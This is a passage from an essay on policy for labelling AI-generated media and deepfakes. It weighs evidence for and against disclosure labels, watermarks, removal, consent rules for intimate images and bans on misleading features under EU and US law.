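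The EU's lighter disclosure duty for satire suits case C well. The audience can enjoy the joke, and anyone who wonders whether it's real can find out. The duty does less for the target of the joke. The Commission says makers of satire still have to respect other people's rights, and labelling an unlawful deepfake doesn't make it lawful.

### The case for labels

A remedy can have a weak effect on each person and still be worth using. A fake confession might reach a million voters and, without a label, persuade 100,000 of them that the candidate took a bribe. A warning that halved its influence, as Clark and Lewandowsky's roughly did, would leave 50,000 fewer people misled, which is more than the margin in many elections. The smaller labels on social media posts would probably help fewer people, but software can add them to thousands of posts at little cost.

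Marks also help people whom the experiments don't study. A journalist can check a suspicious clip in a minute instead of spending an afternoon looking for odd shadows. A platform that finds a mark in one copy can look for others, and police investigating a fake can learn which company's tool to ask about. Ordinary viewers don't need to notice the mark for any of this to work, but the mark does have to survive. The evidence that platforms strip marks is therefore a stronger objection to current practice than to marking itself.

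Labelling rules are also easier to enforce than rules against lying. To punish a lie, an authority usually has to show that a claim was false, and perhaps that the speaker knew it. Under Article 50 it has to show that a professional published an unlabelled deepfake, and the Commission says intent to deceive is not required. Any person can complain to the authorities. Judging by the fake-trailer channels on YouTube, sellers seem to respond when a missing label costs them money, at least while the threat lasts.

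Finally, people may have a right to know what they are looking at, whether or not knowing changes their reaction. The Commission says the rules help people make informed decisions, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which users wanted platforms to label all AI-made content. A patient may want to know that a doctor has a financial interest in a treatment even if she still accepts it. On this view, the finding that warned viewers still thought badly of the official doesn't count against the warning.

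This argument justifies honest labels, but not treating them as protection. A label required because people have a right to it succeeds when they notice and understand it, while one required to keep elections fair succeeds only if fewer people are misled. The Commission gives both reasons for the same rule, along with reducing fraud and preserving trust, so a label could meet the first standard and fail the second.

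### The case against labels

Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that watermarks may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. Critics also worry that watermarks will make people too confident about unmarked content. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 realistic pictures, of which 900 are photographs, 80 are harmless AI pictures and 20 are AI fakes made to deceive. The platform finds marks on 72 of the harmless AI pictures but on only four of the fakes, because the deceivers took more care. That leaves 924 unmarked pictures, of which 24 came from AI. The chance that a picture came from AI is therefore 2.6% if it is unmarked, compared with 10% for the whole feed, so a viewer has good reason to think that an unmarked picture is probably a photograph.

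But 16 of the 924 (1.7%) are fakes made to deceive, compared with 2% before the platform labelled anything. A viewer can learn a lot from the labels about who used AI but almost nothing about who is lying. A viewer who takes a missing label as a sign of honesty will be too trusting, and Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labels slightly raise belief in unlabelled pictures.

Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) praises several of the answers in the EU's code of practice but criticizes the code more broadly for a structural shortcoming. It stresses that disinformation, scams and content moderation pose many different problems. The invented feed supports this concern, because a system that finds 76 of 100 AI pictures would help a company keep them out of its training data but would do little for a fact-checker.

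Much of the harm also falls on honest people. Those who label their work lose some of their audience, as Carney and colleagues found on TikTok, while those who hide their use of AI keep theirs. True reports with AI-made illustrations lose credibility too. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, warned in *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that the draft guidelines defined deepfakes so broadly that trusted media would have to label far too much. Broadcasters have an interest in carrying fewer labels, but the labelling experiments suggest that their worry is reasonable. The final guidelines exclude ordinary special effects and small edits such as colour correction.

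Mistaken labels add to these problems. Sekwenz describes a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the hand-checked videos carried a warning despite containing harmless information. Those warnings concerned a topic, not AI, so the figure can't predict how often AI labels will be wrong. It does show why people need a way to appeal, since a mistaken AI label could lead viewers to doubt a journalist's genuine film of a massacre.

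Some objections to watermarking have less evidence behind them. In August 2026, critics claimed that watermarks make AI-written text worse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected this claim, as Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, set out how it would mark Claude's text.

The objections are stronger reasons not to rely on labels than not to have them. The false confidence comes mostly from misunderstanding what a missing label means, and a platform could explain beside its labels that many fakes don't have one. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a notice would help, and Clark and Lewandowsky's results with a generic warning suggest that it might also make people doubt genuine videos.

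### Harm labels and explanations

In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the label that lowered belief most combined an AI notice with a warning that the post could mislead. Such warnings can also cover real photographs with false captions. But somebody has to decide what is misleading, which takes time and invites accusations of bias. A few deepfakes in the audit drew most of the views, so reviewers could reach much of the audience by starting with the most popular ones.

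Explaining how or why someone made a fake seemed to help people resist the false psychic and disregard inadmissible evidence. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing such explanations on deepfakes but haven't yet done so.

The draft code that Sekwenz examined would allow labels that open to show more detail, such as which part of a picture AI had changed. That is useful to someone who is already curious, but a viewer scrolling past won't open the label. The added detail also covers what the software did and leaves out the maker's motive, which may matter more in the case of the bribe clip.

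### Removal and consent

A person who never sees a fake can't be influenced by it, so removing one early should work better than any label. Platforms already report far more removals than labels. In an EU database of decisions on "synthetic media", Sekwenz counted about 129.8 million reports of removals, 19.1 million of reduced visibility and 1.4 million of labels. These figures count reports, not separate posts, and platforms may have removed many of the posts for reasons unrelated to AI.

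Platforms usually remove a clip after many people have watched it, and removal doesn't change what those people remember. Wrongly removing a video is also worse than wrongly labelling it, because people can still watch a labelled video. Judge Mendez struck down California's attempt to make platforms remove election deepfakes, so American lawmakers have limited room to require removal for political speech.

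Lawmakers have more room to regulate where the harm is to a person's privacy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

The EU has gone further by requiring consent. Since 2 December, its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has forbidden companies to offer AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that could foreseeably make such images and lack reasonable safeguards, and forbids professional users to make them deliberately. It excludes cartoons. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the cap for a missing label.

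The legislators treat these images as a form of sexual violence, which a caption saying "AI-generated" would not make up for. Similarly, Petrova describes politicians losing support among viewers who doubted the clips. Where the harm to the person shown doesn't depend on viewers being fooled, consent is a better test than disclosure.

Extending that test to politics would be much harder to justify. Few politicians would consent to a fair but unflattering parody, so a general consent rule would let them veto critical parodies. A narrower rule could require consent only for realistic clips that the maker passes off as genuine. That would exempt labelled parodies but leave their targets' reputations unprotected.

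### Prohibiting the misleading feature

Under Taha's proposed ban on highlighting a misleading feature, regulators would not have to search for a disclaimer that works. The failures of "results not typical" and the SEC's warning support the ban, but the blunter fund warning and the stated average weight loss corrected many people's beliefs without one.

A ban is easiest to defend when the seller can drop the feature and keep the product. An antacid works just as well without "aluminum-free" on the box. A chatbot can comfort someone without claiming to be a real woman in New York, and Luria applies the same idea in proposing to remove chatbots' lines about human experiences. Kleinert and colleagues' experiments offer some support for such limits, but they don't show how much attachment would remain if a companion stopped imitating a person and its users had always known it was a chatbot.

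Replika's users suffered when the company changed companions they already loved, so a limit would do less harm if it applied to new products first. Regulators also have to be able to find the seller, which is much easier with companies that run popular chatbots than with people who make fake news clips.

The proposal fits deepfakes less well. Without the resemblance to the official, the bribe clip would show only a stranger talking in a bar, so banning the resemblance amounts to banning the clip. A US court would then ask whether a label could have prevented the harm while restricting speech less. In the experiments, about half of the warned viewers still relied on the confession, which partly supports the government's case that a label isn't enough. But the other half didn't, and a judge could reasonably see that as a reason to try a better label first.
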